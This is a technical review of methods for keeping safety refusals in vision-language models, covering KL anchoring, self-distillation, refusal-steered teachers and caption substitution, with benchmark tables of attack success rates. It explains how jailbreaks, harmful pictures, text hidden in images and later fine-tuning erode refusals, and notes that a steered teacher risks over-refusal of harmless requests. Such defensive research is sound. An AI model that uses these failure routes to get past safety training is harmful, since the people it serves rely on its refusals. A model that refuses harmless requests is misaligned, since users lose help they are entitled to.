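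A KL penalty can make safety training less effective when the reference model is less safe than the goal, because it holds the model close to that reference. *Safety Instincts* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach text models to resist jailbreaks, with a KL penalty towards the starting model. With a penalty weight of 0.005, the model withstood 98.3% of attacks. Doubling the weight lowered this to 93.6%.

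For preference training on text, a developer can start training from the vision-language model and still use the original chat model as the reference. DPO needs only one number per answer from the reference model, and Li, Lin and Pei computed these numbers before training, so the chat model need not stay in memory. For pairs that include images, the text model again cannot process the full prompt. In either case, the two models must share a tokenizer, and the code should leave out any special image tokens that only the vision-language model has.

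### From text-only experiments to vision-language training

The experiments on emergent misalignment, SafeGrad and PACT are all text-only. Their main results also concern a different cause of damage, training data that contained harmful answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless news data alone without any penalty, the ASR on HarmBench rose only from 7% to 8%, so there was hardly any damage to prevent. PACT lowered the ASR to 6% and reduced task accuracy from 90.9% to 88.6%. Vision-language training on filtered data, by contrast, raised LLaMA-2 Chat's text ASR fivefold. The three experiments don't show how well a KL penalty works when harmless data cause this much damage.

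*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) notes that alignment methods that seem robust in text have proved brittle once images are involved. A literature search found no vision-language training run that both used a KL penalty towards the original text model and measured refusals or ASR, though one may exist.

In *LinguDistill*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) continued training a small vision-language model (460 million parameters), using forward KL to keep it close to its original text model on the image data that depend most on language. Ordinary training lowered its average on text-only benchmarks from 44.4% to 38.2%, and the KL term brought it back to 44.4%. But the KL term also weakened the model's visual ability. The average on documents and text in images fell from 62.9% to 59.2% with ordinary training and to 55.7% with the KL term. Applying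 the KL term to all the image data lowered that average to 46.1%. The benchmarks cover language, documents and general questions about images, and none tests refusals.

In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) measured safety, but they used KL to preserve the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts. They trained the language part of LLaVA-1.5-7B on text alone, with one loss term that made harmful answers less likely, another that taught refusals, and a forward KL term that tied the model to its own earlier state on the ordinary prompts. On held-out harmful text prompts, the ASR fell from 16.2% to 6.0%. On two sets of attacks that combine text and images, it fell from 75.7% to 7.5% and from 37.5% to 1.8%.

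The KL term in that experiment protected usefulness, while the other two terms were meant to improve safety. The KL term also used the already damaged vision-language model as its reference. The result is still encouraging for anchoring, because it shows that safety training on text prompts can carry over to prompts with images. A KL penalty on harmful text prompts might do the same, but it would only preserve refusals that the chat model learned from text, whereas Chakraborty and colleagues trained the model against harmful answers.

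## Training on the text model's own responses

Self-distillation keeps the new model close to the reference model through the responses it trains on. In the off-policy version, the reference model writes the responses before training starts. In the on-policy version, the new model writes responses during training and the frozen reference model scores every token. Both versions minimise a KL divergence from the reference model, but on different responses.

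### Off-policy: the reference model writes the responses

The simplest off-policy procedure uses text prompts that have nothing to do with the images:

1. Collect text prompts, such as the mixture of ordinary conversations, harmful requests and harmless but dangerous-looking requests suggested for the KL penalty.
2. Have the original chat model answer them, and save the answers.
3. Remove answers that shouldn't be preserved, such as compliance with a harmful request.
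4. Mix the remaining examples into the image data and train on everything with cross-entropy.

The reference model doesn't have to stay in memory, and the training code needs no new loss term. The share of text examples in the data plays the role of the penalty weight λ.

Another off-policy procedure rewrites the answers in the task data. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced it for text models in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They showed a chat model each instruction with the dataset's answer, asked it to write its own response using that answer as a guide, and then trained it on that response. In mathematics, they kept the original answer whenever the rewritten one reached a different result. The rewritten answers are closer than the originals to what the model would write unaided, so its weights should have to change less to learn them.

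If the reference model samples a response y to a prompt x and the new model trains on it, the average loss over all possible responses is

E[−log π_θ(y|x)] = KL(π_ref‖π_θ) + H(π_ref)

Here π_ref and π_θ are the probabilities that the reference model and the new model give to a whole response, and H is the entropy of the reference model's responses. As with single tokens, the entropy is fixed, so minimising this loss also minimises forward KL. In the earlier example, the average cross-entropy at the first token is 1.22 and the entropy is 0.39, and the difference is the forward KL of 0.83.

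Training on sampled responses is noisier than using a KL penalty, which uses the whole distribution at each position. At the start of training, both models give "Sorry" a probability of 0.90. About nine samples in ten begin with "Sorry" and push its logit up with a gradient of 0.10, while the rest push it down with a gradient of 0.90. These gradients cancel on average, but each example still moves the weights a little. A model that sees the same saved responses many times can also start to memorise them.

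The link to forward KL is exact only if the reference model samples at temperature 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Sorry" in the example rises from 0.90 to 0.99. This strengthens the refusal, but the same setting makes answers to ordinary questions less varied. Removing harmful answers also changes the target, which is useful here because the new model then learns to imitate only the reference model's acceptable behaviour. When the reference model rewrites the dataset's answers, the target is its distribution given a prompt that contains the dataset's answer, so training moves the new model towards both the new task and its old way of writing.

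### On-policy: the new model answers and the reference scores

For an on-policy anchor on text prompts, each training step works as follows:

1. The new model samples a response to a text prompt, using its current weights.
2. Both models process the prompt and this response, and each produces a next-token distribution at every position.
3. The code computes the reverse KL at each position, averages it and adds it to the loss on the image data.
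4. The weights change, and the new model samples fresh responses at the next step.

Over whole responses, this minimises

E[log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

where y now comes from the new model. This is the reverse KL. In practice, the code treats each sampled response as fixed when it computes the gradient, so it ignores how a change in an early token would alter the later positions that the model reaches.

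*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning in which each token's reward is its log probability under the scoring model minus its log probability under the trained model. In the example, the rewards are 1.10 for "Sorry", −2.48 for "Sure" and −0.69 for "The". The average reward, weighted by how often the trained model writes each token, is −1.23, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

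The on-policy version covers the trained model's own mistakes. If each model answers the harmful request 1,000 times, about 600 of the trained model's responses begin with "Sure", compared with about 50 of the reference model's. A developer who removes harmful answers from the reference model's responses will probably delete most of those 50, so only on-policy training gives much guidance about how to continue a reply that begins with "Sure".

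That guidance is weak if the reference model has shallow safety alignment, because it may continue the harmful reply too. *SafeSteer* describes this weakness in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which could not keep refusing deeper into a response.

The KL direction at each token can be chosen independently of which model generates the response. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method with reverse KL but got the best results with forward KL, computed on the new model's responses.

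### Evidence that rewritten answers protect refusals

Yang and colleagues tested rewriting on Llama-2-7b-chat, the chat model whose refusals weakened so much in Lee and colleagues' vision-language experiment. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on seven text datasets, then gave it harmful requests from AdvBench, with and without an adversarial suffix (text added to make the model comply). They also measured its win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to ordinary requests over an older OpenAI model's. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) with the suffix was 11.2% and the win rate was 66.0%. The table shows the results after fine-tuning, with safe-response rates converted to ASRs.

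| Fine-tuning data | ASR, original answers | ASR, rewritten answers | Win rate, original answers | Win rate, rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.2% | 34.4% | 23.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenFunctions (tool use) | 12.7% | 5.6% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| MagiCoder (programming) | 16.4% | 11.4% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 47.3% | 13.9% | 27.6% | 65.1% |
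| Dolly (general instructions) | 73.5% | 27.3% | 22.1% | 61.6% |
| LIMA (general instructions) | 41.9% | 21.9% | 41.3% | 59.4% |
| OpenHermes (general instructions) | 38.5% | 12.5% | 65.3% | 72.9% |

Rewriting lowered the ASR on every dataset. On the new tasks, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 34.4% on GSM8K and from 34.8% to 36.6% on OpenFunctions, and fell slightly, from 18.9% to 18.3%, in programming.

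These results are closer to a vision-language developer's situation than the KL experiments with harmful training data, because the damage here came mostly from ordinary data. They also show again that language quality and safety don't always change together. With rewritten GSM8K answers, the win rate recovered completely, but the ASR was still three times the original model's.

The ASRs come from a search for stock refusal phrases. This may favour rewriting, because a model trained on its own style probably keeps its usual refusal phrases, while a model trained on other answers might refuse in words that the search misses. Some of the gain could therefore be a change in wording, though a drop from 73.5% to 27.3% is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

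Rewriting protects refusals indirectly, by making the task data less disruptive, but it doesn't add any examples of refusing. The chat model also has to rewrite answers about pictures without seeing the pictures. Adding training on the chat model's own responses to harmful text prompts, which it can write without a picture, targets refusals directly, but Yang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

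### Evidence on forgetting in on-policy training

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to teach a text model new skills from expert demonstrations while preserving its old ones. They call their method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the same name Yang and colleagues gave to an earlier, different method. In the newer method, the model answers a question as the student, then scores that answer as the teacher, with an expert demonstration added to its prompt. Without the demonstration, the teacher would have the same weights and prompt as the student, so their predictions would be identical.

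Anchoring does not need the demonstration. The new model starts with the same behaviour on text as the frozen chat model, so the frozen model is only needed as a reference to limit drift from that behaviour during training on image data. The new model learns the image tasks through the image loss.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their teacher on tool use with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model solved 42% of the problems without demonstrations and all of them with demonstrations. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats (the unit for KL computed with natural logarithms), compared with 1.26 for a model given ordinary fine-tuning on the demonstrations. The teacher is thus a target closer to the original model, though 0.68 is the teacher's divergence, not that of the trained student. When the researchers trained one model on three tasks in turn, it kept its earlier skills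 with on-policy self-distillation, while with ordinary fine-tuning it lost much of each skill once training on the next task began.

A later comparison is less favourable. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on tool use and then measured their average score on five general benchmarks.

| Model | Tool use, before | Tool use, ordinary | Tool use, on-policy | General, before | General, ordinary | General, on-policy |
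|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0% | 60.8% | 55.7% | 64.4% | 59.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1% | 62.9% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 57.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6% | 66.0% | 35.1% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7% | 62.9% | 63.9% | 63.6% | 60.8% | 59.1% |

On-policy training preserved more general ability in three of the four models. The Llama model forgot nothing, but it also got worse at the task it was supposed to learn. That matters less for anchoring, because the developer uses self-distillation only on text prompts. The Qwen3-8B-Base result on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows exact instructions, is more worrying, although this is a base model without chat training. Its accuracy fell from 40.8% to 17.1% with on-policy training and to 33.1% with ordinary fine-tuning.

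Zhu and colleagues propose keeping the demonstration in the teacher's prompt but computing forward KL on the dataset's answers, so neither the teacher nor the student generates text. Their method taught tool use better than ordinary fine-tuning in all four models and also preserved slightly more general ability. Part of the benefit of self-distillation therefore comes from learning a full distribution instead of a single correct token, which doesn't require on-policy responses.

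Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, compared on-policy and off-policy training using the same kind of teacher. In their method, SDPO, a model attempts a programming problem and receives feedback such as an error message. The same model, with the feedback added to its prompt, then scores the tokens of its attempt. For the off-policy baseline, they had the initial teacher write solutions and fine-tuned the student on the successful ones.

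With Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8% on the programming task and the off-policy baseline reached 42.7%. The average on other tasks fell from 43.5% before training to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.4% with the baseline. SDPO, which is on-policy, therefore caused about half as much forgetting, but the difference was only one point and came mostly from creative writing. The baseline was slightly better on IFEval. These results are good evidence that a model learns more from the same kind of teacher when it trains on-policy, but weak evidence that it forgets less.

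On-policy training alone doesn't stop forgetting in vision-language models either. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, taught Qwen2-VL-2B to recognise 200 kinds of object in ten rounds of 20. On-policy reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but still a good deal. Correct responses varied widely in their KL divergence from the frozen model of the previous round. Rewarding only the correct responses with below-average KL reduced forgetting, and rewarding only those with above-average KL made it worse. Staying close to the earlier model therefore seems to help beyond the use of on-policy responses. The study measured recognition of earlier objects and didn't test refusals.

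### Distillation in the Qwen models

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team distils its smaller text models in two stages. In the off-policy stage, the smaller models train on responses written by larger ones. In the on-policy stage that follows, they write their own responses, and training minimises the KL divergence between their predictions and those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B.

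The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) credits this approach, which the Qwen team calls strong-to-weak distillation, for the performance of its small vision-language models. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 71.6% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63.4% for the text model Qwen3-8B. On IFEval the two are almost equal, at 83.7% and 83.0%.

On all ten text benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B beats the original Qwen3-4B but trails Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later text model of the same size. Most of the gaps with the later model are under three points, but on Arena-Hard, which tests open-ended requests, Qwen3-VL-4B scores 30.4% and the later model scores 43.4%.

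Distillation can therefore produce a vision-language model with strong text ability. But the teacher here is a larger model, so the scores combine newly learned ability with ability the student kept. These benchmarks also don't measure refusals.

### Frozen or moving teacher

Shenfeld and colleagues let the teacher follow the student. After each update, the teacher's weights become

teacher ← (1 − α) · teacher + α · student

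which is an exponential moving average (EMA). With α = 0.01, the original weights make up half of the teacher after 69 steps and about 5% after 300. With α = 0.05, they fall to half after 14 steps. In a vision-language run with thousands of steps, such a teacher would soon contain the same damage as the student.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, tested how much this matters for refusals. Chat models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language like Javanese. The researchers gave the student the request in the other language. The teacher also received the English version and an instruction to reason in English first. They used the teacher's predictions to train the student to refuse in both languages. The table shows on-policy results for Qwen3-8B on two sets of harmful requests and two tests of general ability.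 The ASR here also counts invalid responses.

| Teacher | ASR on MultiJail | ASR on PKU-SafeRLHF | Knowledge (MMMLU) | Mathematics (MGSM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 21.7% | 22.1% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| Frozen, α = 0 | 10.0% | 7.6% | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Moving, α = 0.01 | 12.0% | 6.7% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Moving, α = 0.02 | 14.7% | 6.7% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| Moving, α = 0.05 | 35.5% | 22.2% | 58.5% | 69.2% |

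The slowest-moving teacher did about as well as the frozen one on safety but worse on general ability. With α = 0.05, the model had a higher attack success rate on MultiJail than before any training.

In SDPO, by contrast, a slowly moving (EMA) teacher did slightly better than a frozen one, with a best accuracy of 49.3% against 48.8%, though the difference was within the error range. A teacher that copied the student at each step reached only 36.1% before training diverged. A moving teacher can help with a new skill because it improves along with the student. But when the goal is to preserve the original model's behaviour, changing the teacher can only lose some of it, so a frozen reference model is the better choice for a vision-language developer.

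Qin and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy training. The two were about equally safe for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, but on-policy training was much safer for Llama-2-7B, with an attack success rate of 2.5% on MultiJail compared with 8.9%. It was also safer for Qwen2.5-7B, with 5.9% compared with 10.4%. Both methods used reverse KL, so these gaps come from the source of the responses.

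### Responses from another model can make refusals worse

Not every well-behaved model can supply the refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, had OpenAI's o1-mini answer about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on the answers. On MultiJail, o1-mini had an ASR of 3.1%, lower than any of the students.

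| Student | ASR before | ASR, all answers | ASR, plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

All three students became less safe, although the change for Llama was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the cause was harmless but borderline answers, such as careful discussions of a sensitive topic or of an unsafe role-play. A classifier put about a third of o1-mini's answers in this category. Training on plain refusals alone made Qwen and Llama safer than before training, but Gemma's ASR was still more than double its original value. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 5 to 8 points in the main experiment, and using only plain refusals didn't prevent the loss.

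The self-distillation methods above avoid one cause of this damage. The gradients initially average to zero when a model trains on its own unfiltered samples, but not when it trains on another model's answers. Training on another model's answers also makes it learn a new style along with the refusals. Results from Qin and colleagues support this. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on safe responses generated with GPT-4o cut its score on the multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%. The score was 46.6% after off-policy self-distillation and 48.2% after on-policy.

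Putting refusals from another source in the teacher's prompt can do similar harm. When Qin and colleagues showed the Llama teacher ready-made refusals instead of the English request, the knowledge score fell to 18.6%, and the attack success rate on MultiJail was 11.6% rather than 2.0%. They suspect that the student learned a shortcut from the leaked answers.

Vision-language developers should let the original chat model write the text responses, then check their content, because self-distillation will also preserve the model's borderline answers. Zhang and colleagues' results are a reason to prefer plain refusals for clearly harmful prompts.

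### A teacher steered towards refusal

As a teacher, a frozen chat model can restore only the refusals it already had. *SafeSteer* builds a stricter teacher from the same model. It finds the direction in which hidden states differ between harmful and harmless requests, then adds that direction to the hidden states at one layer. This teacher refuses almost all requests, including harmless ones.

Training then uses 100 harmful prompts and no general data. The student generates eight responses to each prompt, and the loss compares its predictions with the teacher's on only 50 safety tokens. To choose these tokens, the method has the teacher refuse harmless requests and counts which tokens steering makes more likely. When the unsteered Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated the responses instead, the selected tokens were mostly line breaks, and training on them raised the attack success rate on one benchmark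 from 1% to 75%.

| Model | Average ASR, before | Average ASR, after | General ability, before | General ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9% | 0.9% | 71.7% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6% | 1.5% | 68.9% | 69.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3% | 4.1% | 63.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 3.5% | 63.6% | 63.2% |

The gains were clear for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models. Restricting the loss to safety tokens helped preserve other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.8% in mathematics and programming with the full method, 52.9% when the loss covered the whole vocabulary, and 49.5% with forward KL.

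The method uses the probabilities of the 50 tokens as they are, without rescaling them to sum to 1. Rescaling lowered the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 1.5% to 0.2%, but it also reduced general ability from 69.2% to 66.1%. Without rescaling, the loss isn't a true KL divergence and can be negative, but it limits the total probability the student gives to refusal words.

A teacher that refuses harmless requests could easily produce a student that refuses too much, and none of the paper's twelve benchmarks measures over-refusal. The experiments also cover only text models. The unsteered reference is the better starting point for keeping the chat model's existing behaviour, while a steered teacher makes more sense when the chat model's own refusals are too weak.

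### Whether the restored refusals last

Users often fine-tune a finished model again, with nothing to keep it close to the original. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals learned through distillation survive such fine-tuning. The main teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, a text model with safety pretraining. Its developers rewrote moderately unsafe documents in the pretraining data and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational texts. Ordinary chat models get their safety training after pretraining, and the researchers call this safety post-training.

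The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same architecture as SafeLM but ordinary pretraining. In the on-policy version, the student wrote two responses of up to 256 tokens to each safety prompt. The distillation loss, with a weight of 0.7, was the reverse KL from the teacher over the student's 16 most likely tokens. Cross-entropy on ordinary instruction and safety data, with a weight of 0.3, preserved general ability. The researchers then fine-tuned every model for one pass on GSM8K, which contains only school mathematics, and measured the ASR on four sets of harmful requests.

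| Model | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| On-policy, safety-post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| Off-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| On-policy, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| Safety-pretrained model itself | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

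All of the models looked safe before the mathematics training. Afterwards, only the student that combined on-policy training with the safety-pretrained teacher kept most of its refusals. It also avoided the teacher's poor general ability. The off-policy student used forward KL and the on-policy student used reverse KL, so the experiment can't show whether the gain came from training on the student's own responses or from the KL direction.

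The advantage shrank with larger students from another model family. After GSM8K, the ASR with distillation was 11.57% for Llama-3.2-3B and 11.86% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.74% and 16.66% with safety post-training alone. The students' tokenizers split text differently from the teacher's, so the researchers first had to group tokens that covered the same text. A simpler method that paired tokens by position did worse than no distillation, with an ASR of 23.58% for the 3B model. Self-distillation avoids this problem as long as the vision-language model keeps the chat model's tokenizer.

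Harmful data also weakened the protection. When 10% of the later fine-tuning examples were harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 had an ASR of 51.0% on a different test, compared with 57.4% for safety post-training. At 20% and above, the two rates were about equal.

The result with the safety-post-trained teacher is the most relevant to anchoring, because the reference model in vision-language training is normally a safety-post-trained chat model. On-policy distillation from that kind of teacher gave the student good refusals, but they were no more durable than those from safety post-training alone. Distilling from an ordinary aligned model may therefore restore refusals without making them durable. The evidence is a single comparison between small models, but it is a good reason to keep the anchor in place throughout vision-language training and to measure refusals again after any later fine-tuning.

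Shang and colleagues also applied their method to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. This student model generated responses to text prompts, and SafeLM-1.7B scored them without images. Training also included a cross-entropy loss on VLGuard, a safety dataset with images, and on general image questions from the LLaVA-1.5 data. The vision encoder stayed frozen. For comparison, they trained another model with ordinary safety tuning on VLGuard alone. They then fine-tuned both models on ScienceQA, a set of harmless science questions with images, and tested them on harmful VLGuard prompts.

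| Model | ASR before ScienceQA | ASR after ScienceQA | Accuracy on TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 47.96% | 46.83% | 75.50% |
| VLGuard safety tuning | 0% | 33.26% | 64.56% |
| Distillation from SafeLM-1.7B | 0% | 8.82% | 74.50% |

The rise from 0% to 8.82%, compared with 33.26%, is encouraging because a text-only teacher seems to have made refusals of image prompts more durable. But the distilled model also trained on the LLaVA-1.5 data and extra safety prompts, which the comparison model did not receive. The ten-point difference on TextVQA, a test of reading text in pictures, suggests that the additional image data had a substantial effect of its own, and it may also have helped the refusals last.

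The teacher was also unrelated to the student. SafeLM-1.7B, a text model with safety pretraining, did the scoring instead of the chat model inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The experiment therefore supports distillation from a specially pretrained text model more than self-distillation from the student's own backbone. Using the student's original chat model as the teacher, with the same training data, would test self-distillation directly.

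## Supervising image prompts with a model that cannot see

When a user asks about a picture, the original chat model can read only the question. To supervise the vision-language model on image prompts, a developer must either give the chat model a substitute for the picture, such as a caption, or use a teacher that accepts images. Substitutes lose visual detail, and such a teacher may not refuse harmful images.

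### A harmless question with a harmful picture

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a metal plate engraved with a banknote design and asks, "How do I make good prints with this?" If the photo showed a woodcut of a fox instead, the model should answer the same question fully. The table gives made-up probabilities for the first token of the reply.

| First token | Chat model, question only | Chat model, question and caption | Vision-language model, question and picture |
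|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Sure | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| The | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If the chat model receives only the question, the forward KL is 0.19, and the penalty pushes up the logit of "Sorry" with a gradient of 0.05. If it also receives a caption that mentions the banknote design, the KL is 2.42 and the gradient is 0.85.

Without a caption, the chat model may refuse because it can't see the picture, rather than because the request is harmful. A reply that begins with "Sorry" will probably continue "I can't see a picture", and a vision-language model that learns this reply will also give it for harmless pictures. A larger penalty weight doesn't help, because the chat model gets the same question for the banknote plate and the woodcut, and so has the same distribution over replies for both.

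Anchoring on separate text prompts avoids these bad targets but can leave harmful pictures unprotected. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 harmful pictures in seven categories, including guns, gore and insulting gestures, and generated a caption for each. They then gave models either the caption or the picture and asked them to describe the harmful content. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over the categories.

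| Vision-language model | Its chat model, captions | Vision-language model, captions | Vision-language model, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 24.1% | 25.4% | 95.5% |

On captions, the vision-language models were at most 1.3 percentage points worse than their chat models, so anchoring them perfectly to those chat models on text would have restored almost nothing. Yet they described nearly every harmful picture. The gap between captions and pictures is better evidence than the high attack success rates, which overstate the danger because some categories, such as alcohol and cigarettes, are hardly harmful to describe.

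*Text2VLM* (2025) reports a similar gap for harmful prompts whose key words appear in an image instead of the text. All the models refused less often in this format, even when they understood the prompt.

### Replacing the picture with a caption

A caption lets a text model take part of the picture into account. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, use captions while a vision-language model is running, without any training:

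1. The model answers the question with the picture.
2. The same model judges whether its answer is harmful. If it finds no harm, the user receives the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a caption that includes the details relevant to the question.
4. The model answers again from the question and caption alone, with an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight categories of MM-SafetyBench, in which the text is usually harmless and the picture contains the harm. The attack success rate fell from 51.9% to 9.7% for pictures of harmful words, and from 51.2% to 13.6% for generated images with harmful words underneath. These figures are averaged from the paper's category results, because its printed averages for the undefended model don't match its own rows. On VLSafe, which pairs harmful typed requests with harmless pictures, the rate fell from 79.5% to 8.2%.

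The procedure reduced visual ability only slightly. LLaVA's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell from 64.6% to 64.2%. On three ordinary visual benchmarks, the model wrongly judged its own answer harmful for 0.5% to 1.2% of questions. These benchmarks contain few harmless questions that look dangerous, so they don't measure how much the procedure increases refusals of such questions.

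Removing the picture, which Gou and colleagues say restores the chat model's refusals, explains only part of the improvement. On VLSafe, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 79.5% to 14.4% even when they kept the picture alongside the caption, so most of the improvement there came from the caption, the safety instruction and the second attempt. On MM-SafetyBench, the procedure even had a lower ASR than the same requests typed without a picture, which the researchers attribute to the instruction.

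Captions can also leave out important details. In one of the paper's examples, the question was about the positions of two elephants, but a caption written without the question didn't mention them. A caption can omit a hazard in the same way. If it describes the banknote plate as "a metal plate with an ornate design", the model has no reason to refuse.

The answers from step 4 can also serve as training data. Gou and colleagues generated them for the 3,000 image prompts in VLGuard and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on the original images paired with these answers. This model was safer on MM-SafetyBench than one trained on VLGuard's own human-checked answers, but usually less safe than a model using the full procedure at run time. The comparison covered only harmful prompts, so the trained model may refuse more harmless ones.

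To anchor the new model, a developer could show it the picture, give the frozen chat model a caption instead, and compute the KL divergence between their predictions on the response tokens. The captions only need to be generated once, before training. Gou and colleagues didn't test this method, and their second answer came from the vision-trained model, not the original chat model. The method looks most promising for clearly harmful pictures, where a short caption can name the hazard. The chat model's predictions would be a poor target for counting objects or reading a chart, because the caption would have to include the answer.

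### Typed answers as targets for pictures of text

If the picture contains only text, the chat model can read the same words as ordinary tokens without losing any information. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used this in *Reading, Not Thinking* to repair a loss of reasoning. Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of GSM8K's school mathematics problems when they were typed but only 30.7% when they appeared as pictures. The model could usually read the pictures well enough, but it left out the working, so its answers averaged 32 characters instead of 617.

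The researchers had the model answer typed problems, kept the correct answers, and paired each one with a picture of its problem. They then fine-tuned the language part on these pairs with LoRA. This is off-policy self-distillation, with typed prompts for the teacher and pictures for the student. Accuracy on pictures rose to 92.7%, and accuracy on typed problems rose slightly, to 94.1%.

The improvement carried over to other subjects. After InternVL3-8B trained on GSM8K, its accuracy on pictures of MMLU knowledge questions rose from 33.9% to 68.0%. But when Qwen3-VL-8B trained on MMLU, its accuracy on typed MMLU questions fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. The models' scores on the image version of MMMU-Pro, a separate test, changed by at most 1.3 points.

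Sun and colleagues didn't test safety, but a developer could use the same procedure to train refusals. The developer would render harmful text prompts as images and use the original chat model's refusals of the typed prompts as targets. The problem is similar because the model already has the required behaviour but doesn't show it when the text is in an image. This method covers attacks that put written instructions in an image, but it can't provide a target for the banknote plate, which has no typed equivalent until someone describes it.

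### Giving the text model the student's keys and values

*LinguDistill*, by Irawan and colleagues, lets the original text model use the picture without first turning it into words. It does this through attention. In each layer, a model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, then mixes in their values according to how well the keys match. Tokens after a picture therefore receive information about it through the picture's keys and values.

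Each training step works as follows:

1. The vision-language model, as the student, processes the picture and text and stores its keys and values at every layer.
2. The frozen text model computes its own queries for the text.
3. At every layer, the text model applies those queries to the student's keys and values.
4. The text model produces a next-token distribution, which serves as the student's target.

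In symbols, the text model's attention output is

softmax(Q_text · K_studentᵀ / √d) · V_student

where d is the length of a key vector. Positions that come later in the sequence are masked out. The method needs no extra modules, because the student's language part has the same architecture as the text model. The developer discards the text model after training.

The loss at each response token is

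α · T² · KL(p_T‖q_T) + (1 − α) · cross-entropy

Here p_T and q_T are the text model's and student's distributions, flattened by dividing their logits by a temperature T. The number α sets the share of the loss that comes from distillation.

Irawan and colleagues started from nanoVLM, a vision-language model with 460 million parameters, and used the text model inside it, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, as the teacher. They trained each version for 4,000 steps with the image encoder frozen. Of the 17 image datasets in the full training data, eight depend mainly on language and knowledge, and nine concern documents, charts and text in images. The main version used all 17 but set α to zero for the nine document datasets.

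| Training | Text only | Documents and text in images | General image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.444 | 0.629 | 0.401 |
| All data, no distillation | 0.382 | 0.592 | 0.390 |
| Language-heavy data, no distillation | 0.384 | 0.587 | 0.383 |
| All data, distillation on all of it | 0.388 | 0.461 | 0.361 |
| Language-heavy data, distillation on all of it | 0.424 | 0.512 | 0.379 |
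| All data, distillation on the language-heavy part | 0.444 | 0.557 | 0.374 |

Choosing language-heavy data without distillation hardly improved text ability, and neither did distilling on all the data. The distilled versions also differ in α and T, which could partly explain their scores. The paper lists α = 0.7 and T = 4 for both its main version and a supposedly stronger one, so the main version's settings are uncertain. This uncertainty probably matters little, because a weaker version with α = 0.3 and T = 2 scored 0.445 on text and 0.557 on documents.

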